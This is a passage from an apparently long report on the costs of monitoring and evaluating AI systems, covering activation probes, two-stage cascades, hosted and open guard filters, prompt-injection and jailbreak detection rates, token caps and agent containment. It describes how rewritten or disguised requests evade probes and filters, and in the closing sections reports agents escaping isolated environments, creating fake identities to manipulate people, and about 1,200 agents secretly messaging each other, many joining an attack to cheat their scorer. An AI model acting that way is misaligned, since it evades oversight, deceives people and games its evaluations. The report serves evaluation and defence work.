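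Running a probe takes almost no computation because the model has already calculated the activations in order to write its answer. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) used Llama 3.3 70B, which has 8,192 activations per token at each layer. The paper's best probe needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion, roughly a million times as many. These figures exclude running Llama itself, which the operator does anyway.

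McKenzie and colleagues wanted to detect high-stakes conversations, where a mistake could do serious harm. They had no large labelled collection, so they asked GPT-4o to invent situations and then write messages about them in different tones, lengths and languages. They removed ambiguous messages and ones where a word such as "minor" revealed the label. They tested the probe on six outside datasets, including medical notes, conversations about mental health and requests to use software tools.

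The probe's average AUC was above 0.91, which is good for a classifier trained entirely on invented text. When McKenzie and colleagues set each monitor to flag 1% of low-stakes conversations, the probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best language model. The probe did about as well as models with 8 to 12 billion parameters and worse than the largest ones. It did particularly badly on the mental-health conversations, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

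GPT-4o also labelled the test data, so the probe may partly have learned what GPT-4o labels as high stakes. Human labels on a subset mostly agreed with GPT-4o's. The language models in the comparison were open models from 2024 and 2025, so a current one would probably catch more than 55%.

Adding 32 labelled conversations from the setting where the probe would be used clearly improved it, and with enough of these conversations it did better than Llama 3.3 70B given the same text. Labelling 32 conversations takes about an hour, but half of them have to be high-stakes, and a team may have to search a long time for 16 real cases or write its own.

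Training a probe took up to two hours on one data-centre card once the activations had been saved. The whole project cost about $7,000 in computing, including failed experiments and the much more expensive language models used for comparison.

### False alarms and staff time

Suppose that 100 of the service's million conversations are harmful and that the probe detects them as well as it detected high-stakes ones. It would catch 43 of them and also flag 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999 false alarms. About one flag in 230 would be correct. Reading all 10,042 flagged conversations at two minutes each would take 335 hours and cost about $20,100, whereas the computing for the probe would cost less than a dollar.

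The best language model from the same study would hardly help, since it would find 55 harmful conversations while raising the same number of false alarms. A guard could create far more work. On one benchmark, HaloGuard flagged 4.9% of harmless answers and missed 30% of harmful ones. At those rates, it would find 70 of the 100 harmful conversations but raise about 49,000 false alarms, which would take more than 1,600 hours to read.

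The consequence of a flag matters as much as the monitor's accuracy. If a flag makes the charity's chatbot show a helpline number, 10,000 false alarms do little damage and nobody has to read them. But if a flag blocks the conversation, 10,000 people lose access to help. If someone has to read every flag, the team should set the threshold to match the hours it has for reading. Five hours a week is enough for 150 flags, so the threshold should produce about that many.

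### Adding a second stage

A cascade uses a cheap monitor to check everything and passes doubtful cases to a more expensive one. The cost per item is

cost = *c*₁ + *f* × *c*₂

where *c*₁ is the cost of the cheap check, *f* is the share passed on and *c*₂ is the cost of the expensive check. If a probe passes 8% of conversations to Sonnet 5.5, which costs 0.52 cents per conversation, the model bill for a million falls from $5,200 to about $416.

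If staff read whatever the second stage flags, the formula must also include the cost of their time. At $2 per conversation, human review costs nearly 400 times as much as review by Sonnet, so removing false alarms saves far more than reducing the model's work.

The next table applies this to the service's million conversations. It assumes Sonnet 5.5 catches 90% of the harmful conversations it reads and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. In the last row, a more sensitive probe passes on 80% of harmful conversations and 10% of harmless ones. Only the probe's rates at the 1% setting come from McKenzie and colleagues.

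| Monitor | Harmful cases found | False alarms | Reading time | Model bill | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone, 1% setting | 43 | 9,999 | 335 hours | Under $1 | $20,100 |
| Sonnet 5.5 alone | 90 | 19,998 | 670 hours | $5,200 | $45,400 |
| Probe at 1%, then Sonnet 5.5 | 39 | 200 | 8 hours | $52 | $530 |
| Probe at 10%, then Sonnet 5.5 | 72 | 2,000 | 69 hours | $520 | $4,660 |

Adding Sonnet to the probe cuts the total cost by more than 97% but misses four of the 43 harmful cases. The more sensitive probe finds another 33 cases at about $125 each, which is a low price if the harm is serious.

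These savings depend on the two stages making different mistakes. Sonnet may also misclassify conversations that the probe misclassifies. If Sonnet wrongly flagged 10% of the probe's false alarms instead of 2%, the cost in the third row would rise to about $2,100. McKenzie and colleagues found that probes and language models make partly different errors. Averaging their scores often worked better than using either alone, though it didn't improve on the best language model, Llama 3.3 70B.

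A team also has to decide which cases to pass on. McKenzie and colleagues passed on the cases closest to the probe's median score, which made sense because half of their test conversations were high-stakes. In a real service the median conversation is harmless, and they advise against copying this rule. It is better to pass on every case that scores above a low threshold, or to trust very high and very low scores and pass on the cases in between.

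*Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) builds the whole cascade into one probe. It first runs a linear probe and stops if the result is clear. Otherwise it adds terms for combinations of two activations, then three, and so on. On some models and categories of harm, this improved accuracy over a linear probe by up to 10%. The method doesn't need a second language model, so it could suit a team that hosts its own model and can't afford another.

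### Google's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google has since put probes based on this work into its products, which is some of the best evidence that probes work outside a research project.

Their cascade passed about 8% of inputs from a probe to Gemini 2.5 Flash. It made slightly fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide. If all inputs cost the same, the cost formula implies only a twelvefold saving when 8% go to the second stage. The inputs passed on may have been shorter than average, or the 8% and the fiftyfold saving may come from different settings. A team shouldn't expect a fiftyfold saving from passing on 8% of its own traffic.

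Long inputs were the main difficulty because a linear probe averages its scores over every token, so a short harmful passage has less effect as the text around it grows. Suppose 100 harmful tokens score 5 each and harmless tokens score −1. In a text of 200 tokens, the average is 2, which gives an 88% probability of harm. In a text of 100,000 tokens, the average is −0.99, which gives 27%, almost the same as for completely harmless text.

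Some of Google's test inputs contained more than 900,000 tokens, and the linear probe missed 99% of the attacks in long inputs. A better design used the highest average score within any window of ten tokens, with more weight on the most relevant tokens. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless long inputs. Some probes that used the highest single scores instead flagged up to 82% of the harmless long inputs. Training on long inputs also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

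The probes remained weak against adaptive attacks. When another model rewrote requests to disguise them, the chosen probe missed 42% and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques don't much reduce the success of such attacks.

The long-input problem wouldn't affect the furniture shop much, because its customers write short messages. A firm whose product summarises contracts should test any probe on documents of realistic length, with the harmful passage at the beginning, middle and end.

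### Anthropic's classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes separate models that check Claude's inputs and outputs. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples generated from written rules about what to allow and forbid. This first system increased computing costs by 23% and refused 0.38% of real queries.

Anthropic then looked for ways to reuse computation that the main model had already done. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that a probe could match a separate classifier that costs 2% as much to run as the main model. Retraining a copy of the main model's last layer slightly outperformed a classifier that costs 25% as much as the main model. Using either method as the first stage of a cascade cut the cost more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy. The costs were illustrative because Anthropic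 wouldn't reveal the design of its models. Nobody had yet attacked these monitors directly.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar system against that kind of attack. A probe checks every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and passes about 5.5% to a classifier built from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score combines the two results. For a month, the system ran on real traffic and recorded its decisions without acting on them. It would have refused 0.05% of queries.

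A cascade's cost is the cost of its first stage plus the cost of running the second stage on the exchanges passed to it, which explains much of the saving. In an earlier cascade, the first-stage classifier cost a third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of exchanges, so the total was 1/3 + 0.10, or about 0.43 of the cost of running the second stage on every exchange. Using a probe as the first stage lowers this to about 0.055, an eightfold reduction.

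Cunningham and colleagues report a 40-fold saving over a single classifier that reads everything, but that classifier was 50% more expensive than Anthropic's previous system. The saving over the previous system is about 29-fold. Part of the saving came from a newer classifier model and faster software, so another team wouldn't save as much just by adding a probe.

Red teamers spent about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts trying to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They found one serious weakness, and no method that produced detailed answers to all eight target questions. This is strong evidence that the system is hard to break, but weaker evidence that it is harder to break than earlier ones. Testers had found 13 serious weaknesses in the previous system in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up about four, with roughly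 a 12% chance of finding one or none.

A small team can copy the design of this system but not the testing. At $60 an hour, 1,736 hours cost about $104,000.

### Monitoring a rented model

A firm that rents a closed model receives only text, so it can't train a probe on the model's activations. The provider may run its own probes, as Google does, but customers don't choose what those probes detect, and a probe for cyberattacks won't detect an improper refund.

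Such a firm can still build a cascade that uses only text. GPT-6 Luna could read all million conversations for $260 and pass 8% to Sonnet 5.5 for another $416, a total of $676. Replacing Luna with the open guard HaloGuard, run in bulk, would bring the total to about $470. HaloGuard is a small open model with a linear classifier on its last layer, so it is much like a probe that reads the rented model's text. The firm has to pay to run that small model, whereas if it ran its own model, a probe on that model's activations would be almost free.

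Hosting a large open-weight model just to get its activations makes little sense, because two H100s for Llama 3.3 70B cost about $5,500 a month, more than it would cost to have Sonnet read everything. If a firm already hosts an open-weight model, a probe on the model's activations is worth trying, because it needs only some labelled examples and a few hours of computing.

Kramár and colleagues warn that having a large model read everything can double the cost of a service if the monitor is as capable as the main model. For agents the extra cost can be much smaller, because a monitor can read the finished transcript once instead of at every step. In the 50-task example at the start, having Sonnet read the transcripts added about 13% to the cost of running the agent with caching. Checking each action before the agent takes it would cost more, but it is necessary when an action can't be undone.

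Most small organisations have too few conversations to need a cheap first stage. If the furniture shop has 10,000 a month, checking them all with Sonnet 5.5 costs $52. Screening them with Luna first would save about $45 a month in model fees, so a day spent building the cascade would take 11 months to pay for itself.

The shop should instead spend a little more on rechecking the conversations Sonnet flags. If Sonnet wrongly flags 2% of all conversations, someone has to read 200 false alarms a month, which takes nearly seven hours and costs $400. Claude Opus 5.5 could reread those 200 for about $2. If it correctly dismissed three quarters of them, the shop would save $300 a month in staff time.

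## When is it better to buy a managed service?

The furniture shop can have Sonnet check its 10,000 monthly conversations for $52, but someone at the shop still has to write the monitor's instructions and keep it running. A managed service takes over some of that work for a fee. For live filtering of ordinary harmful content, the fee is so low that a small team should almost never run its own server just to avoid it. However, a hosted filter may not catch enough, and in independent tests the best open guard models have usually done better.

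### What companies sell

A hosted filter is one or more guard models that another company runs. The customer's software sends it text and gets back a verdict. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells Guardrails through Bedrock, its service for renting models. Google sells Model Armor, Microsoft sells Azure AI Content Safety, and OpenAI offers a free moderation endpoint, a web address that software can send text to.

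The table prices these for the service in the previous section, with a million conversations a month of 2,000 tokens each.

| Service | What it checks | Price | A million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock Guardrails, content filters | Harmful content and attacks | $0.15 per 1,000 text units | $1,200 |
| The same, with denied topics | Also subjects the customer bans | $0.30 per 1,000 text units | $2,400 |
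| Model Armor | Harmful content, attacks, data leaks, malicious links and files | $0.10 per million tokens after 2 million free | $200 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | Harmful content, attacks, unsupported answers | 5,000 free records a month, then by quote | Depends on the contract |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | Fixed categories of harmful content | Free | Nothing |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B, rented from AWS | A policy the customer writes | $0.07 per million input tokens, $0.20 output | $215 |

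AWS's *Amazon Bedrock* price list defines a text unit as up to 1,000 characters. At four characters per token, a conversation fills eight units. The same amount of text costs more when it is split into many short messages, because a 200-character question uses a whole unit. Google Cloud avoids this by billing per token (*Model Armor*). Microsoft lists its current rate in a price calculator. At launch it charged $0.75 per 1,000 text records (Zarfati, 2023, *Introducing Azure AI Content Safety*).

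The last row is a useful compromise because AWS runs the server, but the guard is an open-weight model that the customer could move elsewhere. The $215 allows for a 500-token policy and 200 tokens of reasoning per conversation.

Companies also sell red teaming. For example, Microsoft's hosted AI Red Teaming Agent runs attacks from its free PyRIT toolkit. Like Dreadnode's attack agent, it mostly saves set-up time. Monitoring platforms store a product's logs, run judge models on them and send alerts. They make the most sense for a team whose agents take many steps, since long runs are hard to track in a spreadsheet.

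Some services supply only the tools for human judgement. AWS charges $0.21 for each completed rating when customers bring their own raters, so 500 ratings cost $105 on top of the raters' pay. A firm that also supplies the experts will quote a price for each job. Before signing, the buyer should check that the quote includes the transcripts and a retest after any fixes.

### The break-even volume

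Running a guard model on a rented server costs about the same whether it checks ten conversations or a million, while a hosted filter charges for each one. The monthly volume at which the two cost the same is

*N* = (*S* + *h* × *w*) / *p*

where *S* is the monthly cost of the server, *h* is the extra staff hours that self-hosting takes, *w* is the hourly cost of staff and *p* is the hosted price per conversation. An H100 running all month costs $2,770. Suppose self-hosting takes ten more hours a month than the hosted filter, including a share of the set-up, at $60 an hour. AWS's content filters cost $0.0012 per conversation, so *N* is $3,370 / $0.0012, or about 2.8 million conversations a month. Below that volume the hosted filter is cheaper.

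| Hosted filter and extra hours of self-hosting | Staff at $30 an hour | Staff at $60 an hour | Staff at $120 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS content filters and denied topics, 10 hours | 1.3 million | 1.4 million | 1.7 million |
| AWS content filters, 10 hours | 2.6 million | 2.8 million | 3.3 million |
| AWS content filters, 40 hours | 3.3 million | 4.3 million | 6.3 million |
| Model Armor, 10 hours | 15.4 million | 16.9 million | 19.9 million |

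Wages matter less when the server needs little attention. If it needs a week of work each month, doubling the hourly wage from $60 to $120 raises the break-even by two million conversations. The Model Armor figures are probably too low, because at that volume a team may need a second server for busy hours. With two servers and staff at $60 an hour, the break-even would be about 31 million conversations.

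A team that rents the server only for a nightly check pays about $53 per million conversations, and its main fixed cost is staff time. The break-even against AWS's content filters then falls to about 520,000 conversations.

Price changes can suddenly reverse the answer. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024) announced an 80% cut in the price of content filters. At the old price, live filtering would have broken even at about 560,000 conversations a month. A firm with a million a month could have had good reason to buy a year's server time just before the cut, but the managed service would have been cheaper for it afterwards.

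Both small organisations in this report's examples are far below these volumes. The furniture shop would pay AWS $12 a month, or Google $1.80. The filter's mistakes would matter far more than its fee, since each extra percentage point of false alarms adds $200 a month in staff time.

### Hosted filters against open guard models

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) is the broadest independent comparison, covering 33 systems from 17 developers. None of the three researchers sells guardrails, and the UK AI Security Institute gave the project a grant. The prompt test used 1,100 harmful requests in 11 categories and 300 harmless ones. A second test used harmful and harmless answers.

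| Filter | How a team gets it | Harmful prompts missed | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict setting | Open weights | 5% | 0% | 4% |
| WildGuard | Open weights | 8% | 0.3% | 9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | Open weights | 11% | 0% | 10% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Open weights | 30% | 2% | 18% |
| Lakera Guard, default setting | Hosted | 10% | 20% | 6% |
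| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | Hosted | 26% | 2% | 30% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | Hosted | 47% | 2% | Not tested |

The false-alarm rates are lower than they would be on harder prompts, because Waibl and colleagues deliberately used only clearly harmless ones. In the harder comparison described earlier, Qwen3Guard's strict setting flagged 46% of the harmless prompts. It is therefore a bad sign that Lakera wrongly flagged 20% of the easy ones.

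A buyer should compare results only for the harms it needs to catch. Azure's standard categories are hate, sex, violence and self-harm, and it caught 90% of the hate speech, 93% of the sexual content and 90% of the self-harm prompts. It caught only 7% of the requests about cyberattacks and 13% of those about invading someone's privacy. Azure could be a good choice for a forum that needs to catch abuse, but the housing charity shouldn't rely on it to block a tenant's question about how to read a neighbour's messages.

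Hosted services got their best result on prompt injection. Lakera caught 95.6% of the attacks, more than any other system, but flagged 14.4% of the harmless prompts. PIGuard, a free detector, caught 92.1% of the attacks and flagged only 0.3% of the harmless prompts. Both test sets were already public, so either detector may have been trained on them. Even so, the difference in false alarms is large enough that a team with a programmer should try PIGuard first.

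Lakera caught 95.3% of jailbreaks but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless requests. The second figure is less bad than it looks, because Waibl and colleagues wrapped the harmless requests in the wording of an attack. They counted each flag as an error, but a security team might want to know that someone was trying such wording.

A filter's results can vary greatly with the subject. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested filters on high-risk medical questions. OpenAI's endpoint blocked only 46% of the harmful ones, while two small open guards, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, blocked more than 98%, with false-positive rates of 6.4% and 1.3% respectively. But ShieldGemma caught just 18% of the harmful prompts in Waibl and colleagues' test. Either study alone would be misleading about ShieldGemma, so it is worth testing any filter on a few hundred of one's own examples before choosing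 it.

### Languages other than English

Two research groups in Singapore have tested hosted filters in Asian languages. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) used 600 English test items that people translated into seven Southeast Asian languages and corrected. It scored each filter by the area under its precision–recall curve, which summarises how accurate the filter's flags are across all thresholds, with 100 as a perfect score.

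In *Lost in Localization*, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) used Singaporean web forums to build a test in Chinese, Malay, Tamil and Singlish, the local variety of English. Most of the researchers work for GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. Their metric was the F1 score introduced earlier.

| Filter | Precision–recall score, English | Precision–recall score, Southeast Asian languages | Average F1, Singapore |
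|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.1 | 90.6 | 82.3 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 92.6 | 84.6 | 63.6 |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 88.0 | 78.3 | 51.1 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 80.0 | 74.5 | 66.2 |
| Model Armor | 79.1 | 72.5 | 69.5 |
| Lakera Guard | 82.4 | 72.6 | Not tested |
| Bedrock Guardrails | Not tested | Not tested | 21.5 |

Every filter scored both in English and in other languages did worse outside English, and the hosted filters had lower English scores to begin with. The precision–recall score may slightly understate how well hosted filters perform, because some return only a few grades, such as low, medium and high, which gives a less detailed curve.

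The Singapore scores are weaker evidence than they seem. About 77% of the examples are unsafe, so a filter that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 87, higher than any system's average. A low score mostly reflects missed harms, and a filter can score well despite raising many false alarms. Chua and colleagues also wrote roughly a fifth of the examples by searching for mistakes in five guards, including those from AWS, Azure and OpenAI. Google's filter and Qwen3Guard weren't among the five, which gave them an advantage.

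AWS's filter scored 66.5 in Singlish but 0.6 in both Chinese and Tamil, so at its default setting it missed nearly everything in those two languages. AWS introduced a Standard tier that supports up to 60 languages and costs no more than the older one (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics*, 2025). A customer who never changes the tier could be paying for a filter that barely works in its users' language.

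Filters can also lack local knowledge. Most filters in Chua and colleagues' test treated a common Singlish expression of frustration, about jumping onto the railway track, as a serious risk of self-harm. When Tasawong and colleagues tested requests for content that breaks local taboos, no system scored above 68, even in English. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre built GuardBench, which has tests in French, German, Italian and Spanish, according to IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*. The charity can't learn from any of these tests how a filter handles Somali, so its caseworker would have to write the Somali examples.

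### What the buyer gives up

A hosted filter can change without the customer doing anything. AWS says in its guide to Guardrails that updates apply automatically, and it advises customers to keep testing. The charity could keep 200 labelled conversations, send them through the filter every month for 24 cents, and check any verdicts that changed. The charity could keep the same version of an open guard for as long as it liked.

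The customer also has less control over the threshold. Tasawong and colleagues found that two open guards had their best F1 at a threshold of about 0.1, far below the usual 0.5. The owner of an open guard can make that change in a minute. Google lets customers adjust its confidence levels, but Bedrock returns an action instead of a probability, so customers have no score on which to set a finer threshold. Customers can't inspect either service's model to find out why it blocked something.

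Privacy depends on where the product runs. If the charity's chatbot uses a model on Bedrock, Guardrails doesn't send tenants' messages to any new company. If it runs elsewhere, the charity has to find out how long the filter's provider keeps the text, who can read it and in which country. Location can also affect the price, as *Amazon Bedrock pricing* for AWS's separate European cloud lists content filters at about €0.26 per 1,000 text units, compared with $0.15 in the main price list.

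Switching suppliers is easier than it used to be, since both AWS and Google let customers apply their filters to other companies' models. The charity would still have to rebuild its banned topics and thresholds for a new supplier. It could reuse its labelled test conversations unchanged, so those are most worth keeping in its own files.

Independence is harder to protect when one company sells both the model and the filter, because it has a commercial reason not to make its own model look bad. None of these studies tested whether any filter favours its owner's model, but Waibl and colleagues found evidence that a shared origin can change a filter's accuracy without anyone intending it. In their first run, a small Mistral model caught about 97% of the harmful prompts, some of which were written by another model based on Mistral's. After they reworded those prompts using other models, its score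 fell to 94%, while the other systems' scores barely moved.

### The sellers' case

Sellers argue that they see attacks on thousands of customers, update their filters constantly and save each customer from hiring a specialist. The last point is the strongest, as the break-even calculation shows. If looking after a server took ten hours a month, the furniture shop would spend $600 in staff time to replace a $12 service.

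The claim about attacks is harder to confirm. Lakera's high detection rates are consistent with it, but a filter can also reach a high rate by flagging too much. Even with constant updates, some attacks still get through. When Waibl and colleagues drew the letters of harmful requests with keyboard symbols, Lakera caught 43% and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, used as a monitor, caught 12%.

The case for buying is stronger when a managed service does something a guard model doesn't. Model Armor scans for malicious files and links. AWS removes personal details such as phone numbers for $0.10 per 1,000 text units. It also sells Automated Reasoning checks, which turn a written policy into formal rules and test each answer against them. These cost $0.17 per 1,000 text units for each policy, so the furniture shop could check all its conversations against its refund policy for about $14 a month.

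The check can prove only that an answer agrees with the rules as someone has written them down, so AWS overstates what it does by advertising "provably truthful responses". If the charity's formal version of eviction law left out an exception, the check would approve wrong advice. A caseworker would have to test the rules before anyone relied on them.

For most small teams, it makes sense either to buy a cheap hosted filter for common harms or to rent an open guard model and give it their own policy. In both cases, they should add their own rules for the failures that matter most, because no general filter will detect, for example, that a refund came five days too late.

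### Who owns the testing firms

Buyers have fewer independent suppliers to choose from than a few years ago, because larger security companies have bought many of them. Cisco bought Robust Intelligence in 2024, and Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, which made the open-source LLM Guard, in 2025. Also in 2025, Check Point announced its purchase of Lakera, F5 of CalypsoAI, and SentinelOne of Prompt Security. OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo, described earlier, followed in March 2026.

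Cisco and Check Point don't depend on selling a leading language model, so they have little reason to hide a model's faults. The risk for a small customer is that they raise the price or fold the products they bought into a larger package. OpenAI has a more direct conflict of interest over Promptfoo because it does depend on selling such a model. In either case, a contract should let the customer export its logs and test cases if the supplier is sold.

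### Publicly supported alternatives

Public money has paid for some of the most useful tools for choosing a filter. The French Centre for AI Safety (CeSIA), where Mariaccia works, runs a live leaderboard that lets users weight detection, false alarms, speed and cost. CeSIA's *BELLS-O* project page also describes a command-line tool that connects to hosted filters, including those from Azure and AWS. A team with a programmer can use it to repeat the comparison after a filter update instead of relying on last year's results.

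Singapore has done the most to support testing directly. In 2023, its media and technology regulator set up the AI Verify Foundation, which publishes free testing software. The original AI Verify toolkit tests conventional machine-learning models for fairness and robustness. Project Moonshot, released in 2024, runs benchmarks and red-teaming attacks on language models, so it overlaps with Inspect and PyRIT.

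The foundation's assurance programme gives organisations access to specialist testers, which software can't. In a 2025 pilot, it matched 17 organisations that were using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms, and published what they learned. Standard benchmarks seldom matched the risks of a particular product, and few organisations had suitable test data ready. Testers often had to examine the steps inside an application as well as its final answers, and people had to check judge models carefully. Singapore has since turned the pilot into a continuing programme.

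These lessons agree with the rest of the evidence, but they are qualitative, and the testing firms that took part had an interest in showing that their work was needed. A small organisation can't tell from the lessons how many serious failures an outside assessment is likely to find, or whether two people with a week and a free toolkit would find the same ones.

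## Which evaluations remain out of reach?

A small team can afford nearly all of the product tests described so far, but measuring the most that the strongest agents can do costs far more. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, reports that agents can now complete some tasks that would take a person weeks. Measuring such an agent requires long tasks, repeated attempts, large token allowances, skilled people to compare it with, and an environment it can't escape.

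### How a spending cap hides ability

Every agent test needs a cap on tokens, steps, time or money. If the agent is still making progress when it reaches the cap, the evaluator records a failure, even though the agent might have succeeded with a higher cap.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this effect together with Irregular, which runs its own cyber tests. AISI gave agents up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Its *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026) reports that success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the token limit, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. For about 8% of the tasks, agents succeeded only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

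AISI warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. That is a gain of about 5.4 percentage points for each of the 4.6 doublings in tokens. If that rate held, reaching 41% would take 200 million tokens. A company that adds safeguards only when a model passes 20% would release this one without them if it tested only at 2 million tokens.

A low token cap distorts results most on long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) found that the minimum number of tokens any agent needed for a task rose with the time a skilled person would take to do it. AISI's round figures are thousands of tokens for a minute of work, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These figures rise faster than the working time, although AISI describes the two as proportional. The Last Ones, a simulated network that agents try to break into, would take an expert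 about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

AISI summarises a model's cyber ability as a time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. For the strongest models, raising the token cap from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to 14. The higher cap also made the past year's trend in horizons about 60% steeper, because newer models gain more from extra tokens.

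The effect is much weaker in some other fields. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five benchmarks. The table shows how much the average score rose when they gave the models more than the largest allowance that published tests typically use.

| Benchmark | Typical allowance | Larger allowance | Average gain |
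|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 tokens | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

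Raising the token limit above the typical allowance brought only small gains on the two software benchmarks, but those allowances are already large. AISI found that performance on these benchmarks rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens, so a team that could afford only 1 million per task would considerably underestimate what a model can do. On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, so someone testing a medical assistant's answers probably loses little by keeping to that limit. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying out an attack.

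Generous scoring accounts for part of these gains. McFadyen and colleagues let an agent submit up to 999 answers per attempt and counted the attempt as a success if any answer was right. In half the runs, they also told the agent whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. A user who asks a model a hard factual question gets no such feedback, so the higher figure overstates how useful the model would be. This scoring is fairer for cyber tests, since an attacker can usually see whether an attack has worked.

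A team can check whether its own cap is too low without paying for a second set of runs. It uses the highest cap it can afford, notes how many tokens each run had used when it first succeeded, and works out the score at every lower cap from those records. McFadyen and colleagues then calculate

*g* = (*y*(cap) − *y*(cap/2)) / log₁₀2

where *y* is the score in percentage points and *g* is the rate of gain per tenfold increase in tokens. They treat anything below 1 as little remaining growth. If 30% of runs have succeeded by 25 million tokens and 33% by 50 million, *g* is about 10, and the team should report the 33% as a lower bound. The check is crude for small tests. With 100 runs, a single late success is enough to put *g* at 3.3.

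### Paying for long runs and human comparisons

At the 50-million-token cap, AISI's runs cost an average of about $10, and none cost $60 or more. Caching probably explains much of the low cost. On Claude Opus 5.5, 50 million input tokens cost $200 at the ordinary price and $10 at the price for reading cached text.

AISI's main suite has 71 short cyber tasks, so five attempts at each would cost about $3,600 per model at the average price. A university group could pay that once, but comparing ten models would cost about $36,000, and repeating the test for each new version or scaffold would multiply the cost again.

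Irregular proposes choosing the cap by the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This figure is high when the cap is too low for almost any attempt to succeed. As the cap rises, the figure falls while more attempts succeed, then rises again when most of the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong.

The token cap with the lowest cost per success is sensible for someone buying an agent, but it may be too low for a safety test. Suppose an attempt capped at 2 million tokens costs $0.40 and succeeds 5% of the time, while one capped at 50 million costs $10 and succeeds 30% of the time. Each success then costs $8 at the low cap and $33 at the high one. But if the successes at the low cap all come from a few easy tasks, no number of attempts at that cap will solve the harder ones. An attacker whose target is one of the harder tasks would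 pay $33, or a hundred times as much if the break-in were worth it.

A time horizon also depends on knowing how long people take. If an evaluator pays three specialists $120 an hour to attempt each of 20 tasks, the comparison costs $7,200 when each task takes an hour and $288,000 when each takes a 40-hour week. Having experts estimate the times instead is far cheaper but less accurate. Leaving people out altogether would remove a comparison that helps to predict how an agent will do on new tasks, as METR points out in a review of ways to measure agents.

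### Containing the agent

An agent that can break into computers has to be tested somewhere it can't harm anyone. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) reports three major incidents in which agents got out of their isolated environments and took unauthorised actions. One happened during AISI's testing, when agents created fake human identities and used them to manipulate people. Even a government institute with specialist staff can't always contain an agent, so a two-person team with a laptop shouldn't give the most capable models a hacking task.

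Evaluators also have to keep intruders out. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that gave METR access to publicly available models. *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that they used $600,000 worth of credits and that nobody noticed for weeks. METR wasn't paying for those credits, but the same theft might have ruined a small team that paid for its own. In May, METR saw attackers systematically probing its systems. It believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information, but it has increased its spending on security.

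Organisations that want early access to unreleased models may have to do the same. In *Capability evaluations are not on track*, Coefficient Giving, a funder of AI safety research, expects rising security requirements to make access harder for outside evaluators, who already struggle to get it.

Hard hacking tests need new targets because leading models now score highly on the routine tests. EquiStamp, an evaluation company, was asked to build a harder version of a popular cyber benchmark, in which models must find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. Chris Canal, who runs the company, told Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) that doing this responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each. The Russian and North Korean governments bid in the same market. Buying 20 flaws for a test would cost $1 million to $2 million,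 and each flaw would lose most of its value once somebody published it.

One AI company told Canal that its model could find new flaws by itself on the open internet. Testing it there would save money, but the agent could attack other people's systems. A safer option is to have the agent search copies of real software in an isolated environment. The evaluator then wouldn't know whether there was a flaw to find, so a failure would be hard to interpret.

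### What one investigation cost

When containment fails, finding out why is expensive too. Before the attack on Hugging Face described earlier, OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages. About 1,200 did so, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how their test's automated scorer worked so they could cheat it.

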